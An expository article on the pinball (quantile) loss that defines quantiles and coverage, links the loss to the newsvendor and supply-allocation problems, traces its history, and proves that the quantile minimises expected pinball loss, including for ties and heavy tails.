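# Pinball loss: why minimising it recovers a quantile, and what happens with finite data

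## Quantiles, coverage and expected loss

The pinball loss scores a numerical forecast by penalising each unit of error at one rate when the forecast is too low and at another when it is too high. Across a whole population of outcomes, the forecast with the lowest average loss is a quantile, a cut-off with a given share of the outcomes at or below it. The two rates determine that share. A limited sample gives only an estimate of the cut-off, and the estimate is usually rough when the cut-off lies far out in the tail, where few observations fall.

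Statisticians also call the pinball loss the quantile loss or the check loss. It is useful when someone needs an estimate other than a central one, for example when a shop wants to stock enough to meet demand on nine days out of ten.

### The distribution function and the quantile

Let Y stand for an outcome that nobody knows yet. Its distribution function F gives, for every number t, the probability that the outcome is at or below t:

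F(t) = P(Y ≤ t).

As t increases, F(t) rises from 0 to 1 and never falls. Suppose Y is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. Then F(3) and F(3.7) are both 0.3, because no outcome lies between 3 and 4. The graph of F jumps by 0.1 at each whole number from 1 to 10 and is flat in between.

Conversely, the quantile at a given probability τ, called the level, is the value that the outcome falls at or below with probability τ. The quantile at level 0.5 is the median, and the quantile at level 0.25 is the 25th percentile. When F is a staircase, this informal definition can fail because there may be no such value or more than one. Here, no t has F(t) = 0.85, since F jumps from 0.8 to 0.9, and every t from 9 up to (but not including) 10 has F(t) = 0.9.

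The exact definition deals with both. For a level τ strictly between 0 and 1, Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, define the quantile as a set, containing every number t that satisfies two conditions:

P(Y ≤ t) ≥ τ and P(Y ≥ t) ≥ 1 − τ.

So at least τ of the probability must lie at or below t, and at least 1 − τ at or above it. Any probability sitting exactly on t counts towards both. Here are the two conditions at work on the numbers 1 to 10:

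| t | P(Y ≤ t) | P(Y ≥ t) | Quantile at τ = 0.85? | Quantile at τ = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | no | yes |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | no | yes |

At τ = 0.85, the second condition requires a probability of at least 0.15 at or above t, which rules out 9.5 and 10, so 9 is the only quantile. At τ = 0.9, it requires only 0.1, so every number from 9 to 10, inclusive, is a quantile. Steinwart and Christmann point out that the set of quantiles is always a closed, bounded interval, and that the outcome has zero probability of landing strictly inside it.

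An equivalent form is often handier. Since P(Y ≥ t) is 1 − P(Y < t), the two conditions collapse into one line, which Valadier (2014), in *Quantiles as minimizers*, writes as

P(Y < q) ≤ τ ≤ P(Y ≤ q).

Valadier also shows this graphically, by filling in each jump in the graph of F with a vertical segment. The τ-quantiles are the x-values where a horizontal line at height τ meets the filled-in graph. At height 0.85 the line crosses the vertical segment at 9, and at height 0.9 it runs along the flat stretch from 9 to 10. Jumps come from ties, where many outcomes share one value, and that value is then a quantile for many levels. Flat stretches come from gaps where no outcome can fall, and every number in the gap is a quantile for the same level.

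Most formulas need a single number, and the usual choice is the smallest member of the set. Arellano (2009), in *Quantile methods*, defines the quantile this way, as the smallest t with F(t) ≥ τ. For the numbers 1 to 10 at level 0.9, that gives 9. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, keep both ends of the set and call them the lower and upper quantiles, here 9 and 10. If F has no jumps and no flat stretches, the two ends coincide, and the true quantile q is the one number with F(q) = τ. This simpler definition is enough until ties or gaps matter.

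### Quantiles that depend on predictors

Forecasters usually know some facts about each case, called predictors. The conditional quantile is the quantile of the outcome among cases with the same predictor values. Formally, we apply the definition above to P(Y ≤ t | X = x), the distribution function of Y among cases whose predictors X equal x.

Paediatric growth charts are the everyday example. According to *Growth Charts*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a five-year-old girl at the 25th percentile of weight for her age weighs as much as or more than a quarter of the five-year-old girls in the reference population. Her percentile among all children would be different and not very useful.

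A conditional quantile can change with x through both the average and the spread. Arellano considers the special case of outcomes of the form μ(x) + σ(x)V, where μ(x) is the average at x, σ(x) is the spread at x, and V is a random term whose distribution doesn't depend on x. The conditional quantile is then μ(x) plus σ(x) times the quantile of V. If V is standard normal, its 0.9 quantile is about 1.28, so the 0.9 quantile of the outcome is about 2.56 above the average where the spread is 2, and about 6.4 above it where the spread is 5. A model that let the average vary with x but ignored changes in the spread would still get the median right, but its 0.9 quantile would be wrong at almost every x.

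### Coverage

The coverage of a quantile forecast is the probability that a new outcome falls at or below it, so a forecast t has coverage F(t). A forecast of the 0.9 quantile is calibrated if its coverage is 0.9. If F has no jumps, the true quantile is calibrated.

With ties, coverage may not be able to match the level τ exactly. For the numbers 1 to 10, the only quantile at level 0.85 is 9, and its coverage is 0.9. No forecast gets closer to 0.85, because the available coverages go up in steps of 0.1. Resin and colleagues therefore require only that τ lie between the probability of an outcome strictly below the forecast and the probability of an outcome at or below it. The forecast 9 meets this condition, since the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9.

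Coverage also depends on whom the probability averages over. Take two groups of equal size. Outcomes in group A are the whole numbers 1 to 10, equally likely, and outcomes in group B are the whole numbers 11 to 20, equally likely. Three forecasters each issue a 0.9 quantile:

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Coverage in A | Coverage in B | Coverage overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
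| 18 | 18 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 18 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

All three forecasters have the right overall coverage, called marginal coverage, but only the first gives the conditional quantiles. The other two are too cautious for A and not cautious enough for B, and these errors cancel in the average.

Resin and colleagues define a check of intermediate strength, which measures coverage separately for each forecast value. It catches the third forecaster, because outcomes that follow a forecast of 18 fall at or below 18 only 80% of the time. It misses the second forecaster, whose forecast never varies, because the check then measures only overall coverage.

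People generally want coverage that is right at every predictor value, but it is hard to get. *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025), a study of forecasts that combine many decision trees, calls this very challenging in general and tunes for accurate marginal coverage instead. That is a reasonable compromise, but the table shows how much error at individual predictor values it can miss.

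Two quantile forecasts make a prediction interval. If F has no jumps, the interval between the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles contains the outcome with probability 0.9, which is its coverage. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes a software package for scoring forecasts, distinguishes nominal coverage, the figure the forecaster states, from empirical coverage, the proportion of observed values that fell inside the intervals. It also recommends checking the two ends separately. A 90% interval whose misses all fall above its upper end still has 90% coverage, but the proportion of outcomes at or below its lower end is 0 instead of 0.05, and the proportion at or below its upper end is 0.9 instead of 0.95.

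### Loss and expected loss

Coverage can be used to check a forecast after the fact, but to choose one, it helps to have a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each pairing of an action with an outcome. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) describes this penalty as the monetary or societal cost of taking an action when a particular observation occurs. In forecasting, the action is the number t that the forecaster reports, and the outcome is the observed value y. The two most familiar losses are squared error, (y − t)², and absolute error, |y − t|.

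A forecaster has to commit before the outcome is known, so it makes sense to judge a forecast by its expected loss, the average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the outcomes 1 to 10 are equally likely and the forecast is 7, the absolute errors are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. They add up to 27, so the expected absolute error is 2.7. Calculating the expected loss for every possible forecast t gives a curve, and any forecast where the curve is lowest is a minimiser.

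The mean of a distribution minimises expected squared error, and any median minimises expected absolute error. For the numbers 1 to 10, each equally likely, the expected squared error of a prediction t is 8.25 + (t − 5.5)², which is lowest at the mean, 5.5. The expected absolute error is 2.5 at every t from 5 to 6 and larger everywhere else, so its minimiser is not unique. These minimisers are exactly the quantile set at level 0.5.

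If the outcome 10 becomes 100 and the other nine stay the same, the mean jumps from 5.5 to 14.5. The median set is still 5 to 6, because the median depends only on how much probability lies on each side, not on how far away it lies. The gap between mean and median can also be large in less contrived cases. In a simulated series of volatile asset prices, Gneiting works out that the best forecast under absolute error is 0.455 times the best forecast under squared error. Both are best forecasts of the same price on the same day, but they differ because the median minimises expected absolute error and the mean minimises expected squared error.

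Absolute error penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, so the median minimises its expected value. The pinball loss can weight the two differently, so its minimiser can be a quantile at any level.

When predictors are available, the forecast is a function of them, and the expected loss averages over predictor values as well as outcomes. Steinwart and Christmann call this average the risk of the function. Because a function can take a different value at each x, the one with the lowest risk minimises the expected loss at each x separately, except possibly on a set of x values with probability zero. For absolute error, that function is the conditional median.

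### Population and sample

Everything so far has assumed that F is known. In practice a forecaster has n observations, and F has to come from them.

The population is every outcome the process could produce, and the sample is the part of it we have observed. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, treats the population as hypothetical and infinite. On his account, saying that a die shows five with probability one-sixth is a claim about an imaginary, endless series of throws with the die in its original condition, so it doesn't guarantee exactly one million fives in six million throws. Fisher also complained that statisticians used one name, such as "mean", for both the true value and its estimate, and he blamed much of the confusion in the subject on this habit. The word "quantile" can cause the same confusion. Suppose five draws from the numbers 1 to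 10, all equally likely, are 2, 3, 3, 7 and 8. The 85% quantile is the smallest value with at least 85% of the outcomes at or below it, which is 8 in the sample and 9 in the population.

The same distinction applies to minimisers. The population minimiser is the forecast with the lowest expected loss, and the sample minimiser is the forecast with the lowest average loss over the observed data. We can compute only the sample minimiser from data.

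The population limit connects quantiles, coverage and expected loss. It is the value an estimator is meant to estimate, and would converge to with unlimited data. Fisher's criterion of consistency, a version of this idea, requires a formula to give the right answer when applied to the whole population.

The criterion matters because a formula can converge to the wrong value. One of Fisher's examples is an old way of estimating a standard deviation, which multiplies the average absolute distance from the mean by √(π/2), about 1.25. For a normal population, the result converges to the true standard deviation as the sample grows. For a population in which the numbers 1 to 10 are equally likely, it converges to 3.13, while the true standard deviation is 2.87.

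An estimator that targets the right quantity can still be imprecise. Fisher notes that even for a normal population, the old formula needs 14% more observations to match the precision of the usual one, which averages squared distances. *Boosting and Additive Trees* (Hastie, 2009), a textbook chapter on combining many weak prediction rules, distinguishes what a loss estimates, which is its population minimiser, from how well it estimates it. The chapter compares two losses for sorting cases into two classes that have the same population minimiser but give different answers on finite data.

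Arellano shows that the sample quantile converges to the population quantile as the sample grows, if the population quantile is a single number. With draws from the numbers 1 to 10, each equally likely, the sample quantile at τ = 0.85 converges to 9. At τ = 0.9 the population quantile is not a single number, and the sample quantile does not converge. It is the smallest value with at least 90% of the draws at or below it. In a large sample, that value is 9 if at least 90% of the draws are 9 or less, and 10 otherwise. Each happens about half the time, whether there are a thousand draws or a million.

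## The pinball loss and the costs it represents

For a forecast t, an outcome y and a level τ strictly between 0 and 1, the pinball loss is

- τ(y − t) when y ≥ t
- (1 − τ)(t − y) when y < t.

At τ = 0.9, each unit by which the forecast is too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit by which it is too high adds 0.1. Levels below 0.5 penalise overestimates more heavily than underestimates. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) applies the loss to remote-sensing estimates of tree height and uses τ = 0.2 as its example, so each unit of underestimate adds 0.2 and each unit of overestimate adds 0.8.

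The two rates always add up to 1, so a single number, the level τ, sets both. The level can't be 0 or 1. At τ = 1, overshooting would add no loss, and any forecast above every possible outcome would have a loss of zero.

### Equivalent formulas

Statisticians usually write the loss in terms of the error u = y − t, which is positive when the forecast was too low. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, uses

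ρ(u) = u(τ − 1{u < 0}),

where 1{u < 0} equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. If u is zero or positive, the bracket is τ, and the loss is τu = τ(y − t). If u is negative, the bracket is τ − 1, and the loss is (τ − 1)u = (1 − τ)(t − y). These are the two cases above.

Programmers often prefer the equivalent form max(τu, (τ − 1)u), which needs no separate cases. Unless u is zero, the maximum is the one positive term, which is τu for a positive error and (τ − 1)u for a negative error.

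The documentation of *tfa.losses.PinballLoss*, a function in a discontinued add-on to the machine-learning library TensorFlow, has a small example in this form. At level 0.1, with outcomes 0, 0, 1 and 1 and forecasts 1, 1, 1 and 0, the losses are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0.1, which average 0.475. The example is a useful test for home-made code, because it is easy to pass the outcomes and forecasts in the wrong order. Swapping them changes the sign of u, which has the same effect as changing the level from 0.1 to 0.9, and the average becomes 0.275.

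Authors also define the indicator differently when the forecast is exactly right. Koenker's is 0 and Gneiting's is 1. The loss is zero either way, because the indicator is multiplied by an error of zero.

One more rewriting makes the link to absolute error plain:

ρ(u) = ½|u| + (τ − ½)u.

The pinball loss is half the absolute error plus a linear term that raises the loss on one side of zero error and lowers it on the other. At τ = 0.5 the linear term is zero, leaving ½|y − t|. Halving a loss doesn't change which forecast minimises it, so the minimiser is the median, as it is for absolute error.

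### The shape of the loss

Plotted against u, the loss is two straight lines that meet at zero. The right-hand line has slope τ and the left-hand line has slope −(1 − τ), so the ratio of their steepness is τ to 1 − τ, which is 9 to 1 at τ = 0.9 and 99 to 1 at τ = 0.99. Because the lines are straight, doubling an error doubles its loss, whereas under squared error the loss would quadruple.

Here are the losses for a forecast of 100 at τ = 0.9:

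| Outcome y | Error u | Absolute error | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −90 | 90 | 9 |
| 50 | −50 | 50 | 5 |
| 90 | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 45 |

An outcome 10 above the forecast costs as much as an outcome 90 below it.

### Choosing a stock level

The two rates can represent real costs. Suppose a seller must choose a stock level t before knowing the demand y. Each unit of unmet demand costs the seller c_u, and each unit left over costs c_o. This is the newsvendor problem, named after the newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. *The Newsvendor Problem* (Porteus, 2008) states that it arises whenever the amount needed is random, someone must decide how much to have before finding out, and the consequences of having too much or too little are known.

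The seller's cost is c_u(y − t) if demand is at least t, and c_o(t − y) if it is less. Divide both rates by their sum, and they become c_u/(c_u + c_o) and c_o/(c_u + c_o), which add up to 1. They are therefore the two rates of a pinball loss with

τ = c_u/(c_u + c_o),

and the seller's cost is c_u + c_o times that loss. The multiplier doesn't depend on t, so the stock level with the lowest expected cost is also the forecast with the lowest expected pinball loss, which is the quantile of demand at level τ.

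Take a shortage cost of 3 and a leftover cost of 1. Then τ = 3/4 = 0.75, and the cost is 4 times the pinball loss. If the seller stocks 20 and demand is 26, the cost is 6 × 3 = 18, and the pinball loss is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, a quarter of that. Now let demand be a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely:

| Stock | Expected units short | Expected units left over | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
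| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The best stock level is 8, the 0.75 quantile of demand. The seller can also find this level by considering one unit at a time. The eighth unit has a 0.3 chance of preventing a shortage that costs 3, an expected saving of 0.9. It has a 0.7 chance of being left over at a cost of 1, an expected cost of 0.7, so it is worth stocking. The ninth unit has an expected saving of 0.6 and an expected cost of 0.8, so it is not worth stocking.

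In practice the two costs come from prices. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) describe a shop that buys Christmas ornaments at $55, sells them at $80 and clears any leftovers in January at $40. A missed sale costs $25 of profit and a leftover costs $15, so τ = 25/(25 + 15) = 0.625. Demand is at most 6 with probability 0.45 and at most 7 with probability 0.75, so the shop should order 7. The shop presumably wants to maximise profit, which is $25 times demand minus the shortage and leftover costs. It has no control over demand, so minimising the expected costs also maximises expected profit.

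A shop that decides to meet demand nine days out of ten implicitly treats each missing unit as nine times as costly as a leftover one. Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, criticised earlier writers on inventory on roughly these grounds. Those writers fixed the probability of running out in advance, a choice that rested on an unstated view of how much damage running out would do. Arrow and colleagues included that damage in their model and derived the probability from it.

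Their model also allows costs that the pinball loss can't represent, such as a flat penalty for running out, however small the shortage. Suppose each unit costs 1 to buy and hold, running out costs 100, and nothing else matters. Their condition then sets the density of demand at the best stock level equal to 1/100. If demand is roughly normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, the best stock covers demand about 95% of the time. If the standard deviation is 20, that falls to about 88%. The best quantile changes even though the costs are the same, so no single τ can represent those costs. The pinball loss fits when each extra unit short costs the same as the previous unit short, and each extra unit left over costs the same as the previous unit left over.

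### Medical supplies

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, carry this reasoning over to hospital beds, ventilators and other medical supplies. Consider one location that pays C for every unit it buys and suffers a loss L for every unit of need it can't meet. The best amount to buy is the quantile of need at level

τ = 1 − C/L.

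This is the newsvendor rule in different notation. An unneeded unit wastes C, so c_o = C. A missing unit causes a loss of L but saves the purchase price, so c_u = L − C. The quantile level is therefore c_u/(c_u + c_o) = (L − C)/L. The total cost is L times the pinball loss at this level, plus C times the need y, which the buyer can't influence. If L is 4 times C, the level is 0.75, as for the seller. If L is 100 times C, it is 0.99. If C is more than L, buying is never worthwhile.

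The rule is different when a fixed supply must be divided among locations. Gerding and colleagues consider dividing K units among several locations, with the same loss L per unit of unmet need everywhere. The best division still gives each location a quantile of its own need, at a level that all of them share, but that level is now the one that makes the quantiles add up to K. The purchase cost and the size of L no longer affect the division.

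Their example has two locations whose needs follow exponential distributions with means 1 and 4. With 5 units to share, the best split is 1 and 4, and each location has about a 63% chance of having enough. With 10 units, the best split is 2 and 8, and the chance is about 86%. So the quantile level measures how scarce the supply is. Using the level 1 − C/L from the buying problem here would be a mistake, since the resulting quantiles would generally add up to more or less than the K units available.

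The choice of decision problem can greatly change how forecasts rank. Gerding and colleagues scored ten models' forecasts of US hospital admissions with Covid-19 on 3 January 2022 by how well they would have guided a hypothetical allocation of 15,000 units among the states. One model ranked third from the bottom on this measure but second from the top on the weighted interval score, which combines pinball losses at several levels. It predicted admissions well in many states, but following its forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

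### Why a 90% forecast isn't meant to be close

A 90% quantile forecast is meant to be above the outcome about nine times out of ten, though people often read it as one that should land near the outcome, perhaps with 90% accuracy. A seller who stocks enough for nine days out of ten expects leftovers on most days, and sometimes a lot of them. Vermorel explains in *Pinball loss function* (2012), a page from the forecasting-software company Lokad, that a quantile forecast is deliberately off-centre, so comparing it with the observed value is misleading.

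The numbers 1 to 10, each equally likely, show how misleading. Compare 9, which is a 0.9 quantile, with 5, which is a median:

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected pinball loss at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 0.45 |

On average, the median is closer to the outcome than 9 is, but it is a poor forecast of the 0.9 quantile. Half of all outcomes exceed it, when only a tenth should, and its pinball loss is about three times as high. The forecast 9 exactly matches the outcome only one time in ten, and an outcome of 1 is no evidence against it, because most outcomes should fall below a 0.9 quantile.

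The same confusion can make a well-fitted model look faulty. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) describes a method that searches for readable formulas for quantiles, and notes that fitting at the 90th percentile pushes the estimates towards over-prediction. The loss is meant to do this, and an analyst who centred the predictions to remove the bias would turn them back into estimates of the middle.

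A lower pinball loss does not always mean a better forecast if the levels differ. For the same ten numbers, the best possible forecast has an expected loss of 0.45 at τ = 0.9 and 1.25 at τ = 0.5. Comparisons between forecasters are fair only at the same level and on the same outcomes.

### History

The symmetric case is by far the oldest. In 1757 the Jesuit scholar Roger Boscovich proposed fitting a straight line by minimising the sum of absolute errors, on condition that the errors average zero. Laplace later advocated the same method. It combines the absolute-error criterion with a condition on the average that is associated with squared error, and the economist Francis Edgeworth called it a "remarkable hybrid". Koenker and Bassett (1985), in *On Boscovich's Estimator*, confirmed this description by working out how the estimator behaves in large samples.

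Edgeworth dropped the condition in 1888, so that absolute error alone determined both the slope and the height of the line. Koenker traces the idea that a quantile is the best choice under unequal linear penalties at least as far back as another Edgeworth paper of that year, *The mathematical theory of banking*, which Edgeworth had read to the British Association in 1886. A bank deciding how much cash to keep against unpredictable withdrawals faces much the same problem as the newsvendor.

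Edgeworth's regression method then received little attention until the 1950s, when researchers recognised the calculation as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that new computational methods could solve. In separate work on the unequal penalties, Martin Fox and Herman Rubin studied in 1964 whether the sample quantile is admissible under this loss, meaning that no other estimator does at least as well in every case and better in some. Gneiting cites books by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Ferguson (1967) for the fact that the quantile minimises the expected loss.

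Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett combined the two lines of work in 1978. They replaced absolute error with the pinball loss in regression, which let them fit a line for any quantile, and they worked out how the estimates vary in large samples. Koenker does not recall anyone recognising earlier that regression for quantiles other than the median might be interesting, so it is fair to credit the pair with quantile regression, though the loss is older.

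The origin of the name "pinball" is less clear. It was in use in machine learning by 2007, when Steinwart and Christmann used it without comment in *How SVMs can estimate quantiles and the median*. Vermorel says, without giving a source, that the graph looks like the path of a ball in a pinball machine, but it seems to look at least as much like a pair of flippers. Forecasters have other names for the loss. Gneiting's lecture slides, *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors*, list "linlin" (for two linear pieces), "hinge" and "tick" alongside "pinball". "Hinge loss" is best avoided, because in machine learning it usually means a different loss, used for sorting cases into classes.

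## Proof that the quantile minimises the expected pinball loss

The proof works by calculating how the expected loss changes when the forecast rises slightly. For example, suppose τ = 0.9 and the forecast rises from 50 to 51. The loss increases by 0.1 for outcomes of 50 or less and decreases by 0.9 for outcomes of 51 or more. Suppose also that no outcomes fall between 50 and 51. If 80% of outcomes are 50 or less, the expected loss changes by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1, so 51 is the better forecast. If 95% are 50 or less, the change is +0.05, so 51 is worse. The change is zero when exactly 90% are 50 or less.

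The same reasoning works for any level and any small step. Write S(t) for the expected loss of a forecast t, and raise t by a small amount h. Outcomes at or below t have probability F(t), and each now costs (1 − τ)h more. Outcomes above t have probability 1 − F(t), and each now costs τh less. Outcomes between t and t + h don't quite fit this pattern, but their probability shrinks to zero as h does. Per unit of h, the expected loss therefore changes by

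(1 − τ)F(t) − τ(1 − F(t)) = F(t) − τ.

The slope of the expected loss is the coverage of the forecast minus the level. When coverage is below the level, the slope is negative and raising the forecast reduces the expected loss. When coverage is above the level, the slope is positive and lowering the forecast reduces it. The newsvendor made the same calculation one unit at a time. Between a stock of 7 and 8, the slope is 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05, and multiplying by the total cost rate of 4 gives −0.2, the change in expected cost from 3.9 to 3.7.

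### Proof for an outcome with a density

Suppose Y has a continuous density f and a finite mean. The expected loss is a weighted sum of two averages,

S(t) = (1 − τ)A(t) + τB(t),

where A(t) = ∫ (t − y) f(y) dy, taken over y below t, is the average overshoot, and B(t) = ∫ (y − t) f(y) dy, taken over y above t, is the average undershoot. Arellano works out each derivative separately:

1. Multiplying out the overshoot gives A(t) = tF(t) − ∫ y f(y) dy, with the integral over y below t.
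2. By the product rule, tF(t) has derivative F(t) + t f(t). The integral has derivative t f(t). Subtracting leaves A′(t) = F(t).
3. Multiplying out the undershoot gives B(t) = ∫ y f(y) dy − t(1 − F(t)), with the integral over y above t.
4. This integral has derivative −t f(t), because raising t removes outcomes from it. The other term contributes −(1 − F(t)) + t f(t). The sum is B′(t) = −(1 − F(t)).
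5. Combining the two, S′(t) = (1 − τ)F(t) − τ(1 − F(t)) = F(t) − τ.

The terms in t f(t) cancel because an outcome exactly at the forecast has zero loss and so adds nothing to either average.

The slope is zero where F(t) = τ, which defines the quantile q when F has no jumps. Because F never decreases, the slope is at most zero to the left of q and at least zero to the right. The expected loss therefore never rises before q or falls after it, so no forecast has a lower expected loss than q.

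Suppose Y is uniform between 0 and 10, so that F(t) = t/10 in that range. At τ = 0.9 the slope of the expected loss is t/10 − 0.9, which is zero at t = 9. The expected loss is 0.45 at t = 9 and 0.5 at both t = 8 and t = 10.

Textbooks often stop here, but this proof doesn't cover ties. Koenker differentiates the expected loss on the condition that the quantile is unique, but uniqueness isn't enough. For the numbers 1 to 10, 9 is the only quantile at level 0.85, but F jumps from 0.8 to 0.9 there, so the expected loss has a corner at 9 and no derivative. Arellano's statement that any t with F(t) = τ minimises the expected loss is true, but no such t exists here.

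### Proof for any distribution

The general proof avoids differentiating the expected loss. It starts with the loss for a single outcome y and follows it as the forecast s moves. While s is below y, the loss falls at rate τ. Once s is above y, the loss rises at rate 1 − τ. The expression 1{y ≤ s} − τ covers both cases, where 1{y ≤ s} equals 1 if y is at or below s and 0 otherwise. Since the loss never jumps, its total change between two forecasts is the accumulated slope:

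ρ(y − t) − ρ(y − q) = ∫ from q to t of (1{y ≤ s} − τ) ds.

The loss has a corner at s = y, so it has no slope there, but a single point doesn't affect the integral. When t is below q, the integral from q to t is minus the integral from t to q. For example, with τ = 0.9, an outcome of 6 and forecasts q = 9 and t = 4, the losses are 0.3 and 1.8, a difference of 1.5. The slope is −0.9 from 4 to 6 and 0.1 from 6 to 9, so the integral from 4 to 9 is −1.8 + 0.3 = −1.5, and the integral from 9 to 4 is 1.5.

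Nakamura and Shiraishi (2025), in *Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests*, derive this formula as a step towards Knight's identity, which they credit to Keith Knight (1998). The identity splits the difference in loss into a part proportional to t − q, which averages to zero if F(q) = τ, and a part that is never negative. In the example, these parts are −0.5 and 2. Statisticians use the split to study estimates from samples, where the first part acts as noise.

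Now take the expectation over outcomes. The expectation of 1{Y ≤ s} is the probability that Y is at or below s, which is F(s). It is safe to average inside the integral, because the integrand always lies between −τ and 1 − τ and the range of integration is finite. The result is

S(t) − S(q) = ∫ from q to t of (F(s) − τ) ds.

This holds for any numbers t and q. If q is a quantile at level τ, the right-hand side is the excess loss of the forecast t, and the theorem follows from the definition of a quantile, P(Y < q) ≤ τ ≤ P(Y ≤ q).

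**The excess loss is never negative.** If t is above q, every s between them has F(s) ≥ F(q) ≥ τ, so the integrand is never negative, and neither is the integral. If t is below q, every s between them has F(s) ≤ P(Y < q) ≤ τ, so the integrand is never positive. The integral then runs from q down to t, which reverses its sign, so it is again zero or more.

The excess loss is zero exactly when t is a τ-quantile. Suppose t > q and the excess loss is zero. Then F(s) = τ for q ≤ s < t, because if F rose above τ before t, it would stay above and the integral would be positive. So the probability strictly below t is τ and the probability at or below t is at least τ, which makes t a quantile. Conversely, suppose t > q and t is a quantile. For s between q and t, F(s) is at least τ because s is above q, and at most τ because s is below t, so the integrand is zero. The case t < q is symmetric.

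The expected loss is convex because its slope, F(s) − τ, never decreases as s increases, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The slope approaches the negative value −τ as s goes to −∞ and the positive value 1 − τ as s goes to +∞. The expected loss therefore rises without limit in both directions and has a minimum.

When F(q) = τ and t is below q, the formula reduces the excess loss to the average of Y − t over outcomes between t and q, with all other outcomes counted as zero. Arellano proves the median version, where the excess absolute error is twice this average. Suppose the outcomes are the numbers 1 to 10, with τ = 0.9, forecast 5 and quantile 9. The outcomes 6, 7, 8 and 9 exceed the forecast by 1, 2, 3 and 4. These sum to 10, and dividing by the ten outcomes gives an excess loss of 1, which matches the difference between the expected losses of 1.45 at 5 and 0.45 at 9. Changing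 the outcome 10 to 100 would add 8.1 to both expected losses and leave the difference at 1.

### Ties and gaps

The expected losses for the numbers 1 to 10 show both a corner and a flat stretch:

| Forecast t | F(t) | Expected loss at τ = 0.85 | Expected loss at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.675 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.650 | 0.45 |
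| 10 | 1.0 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0.825 | 0.55 |

F is constant between whole numbers, so the expected loss is piecewise linear. At τ = 0.85, its slope is 0.8 − 0.85 = −0.05 between 8 and 9 and 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 between 9 and 10, so the minimum is at 9. At τ = 0.9, the slope between 9 and 10 is zero, so every forecast from 9 to 10 minimises the expected loss, including 10, even though F(10) is 1.

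In general, the expected loss has slope P(Y < t) − τ just to the left of t and P(Y ≤ t) − τ just to the right. Because the expected loss is convex, t minimises it exactly when the left slope is at most zero and the right slope is at least zero. These conditions together are P(Y < t) ≤ τ ≤ P(Y ≤ t), which is the definition of a τ-quantile.

Steinwart and Christmann separate the effect of a tie from the effect of the outcomes beyond it. For a forecast a distance v above the largest quantile, which we can call m, their formula is

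excess loss = v(F(m) − τ) + ∫ from 0 to v of P(m < Y < m + s) ds.

The first term comes from probability exactly at m, and the integral comes from outcomes between m and the forecast. At τ = 0.85, a forecast of 11 is 2 above the quantile, so the first term is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The integral is also 0.1, because the outcome 10 has probability 0.1 and lies 1 below the forecast. Their sum, 0.2, is the difference between 0.825 and 0.625 in the table.

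When the quantile is an interval, every point in it has the same expected pinball loss, so the usual choice of the smallest value is only a convention.

### Outcomes with an infinite mean

Some distributions have tails so heavy that the mean is infinite. Suppose Y is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number y with probability 1/y. Its 0.9 quantile is 10, but its mean is infinite. Since pinball loss grows linearly with the outcome above the forecast, the expected loss is also infinite for every forecast. All forecasts therefore tie, so minimising the expected loss does not identify the quantile.

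The expected loss can be infinite, but subtracting the loss of a fixed reference forecast r before averaging avoids this. The recentred loss is ρ(y − t) − ρ(y − r). Since the loss changes by at most max(τ, 1 − τ) for each unit the forecast moves, the recentred loss is at most max(τ, 1 − τ) × |t − r| in absolute value for every outcome y. Its expectation is therefore always finite, and by the integral formula it equals the integral of F(s) − τ from r to t. If the mean is finite, recentring subtracts the same constant from every forecast's expected loss, so the ranking of forecasts doesn't change.

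Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs*, use this device with r = 0 and prove that the quantile minimises the expected recentred loss for any real-valued outcome. In the example, with τ = 0.9, the values are:

| Forecast t | Coverage | Expected recentred loss (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | −2.11 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −2.30 |
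| 20 | 0.95 | −2.00 |

The values are negative because each of these forecasts is better than forecasting 0, and the lowest belongs to the true quantile.

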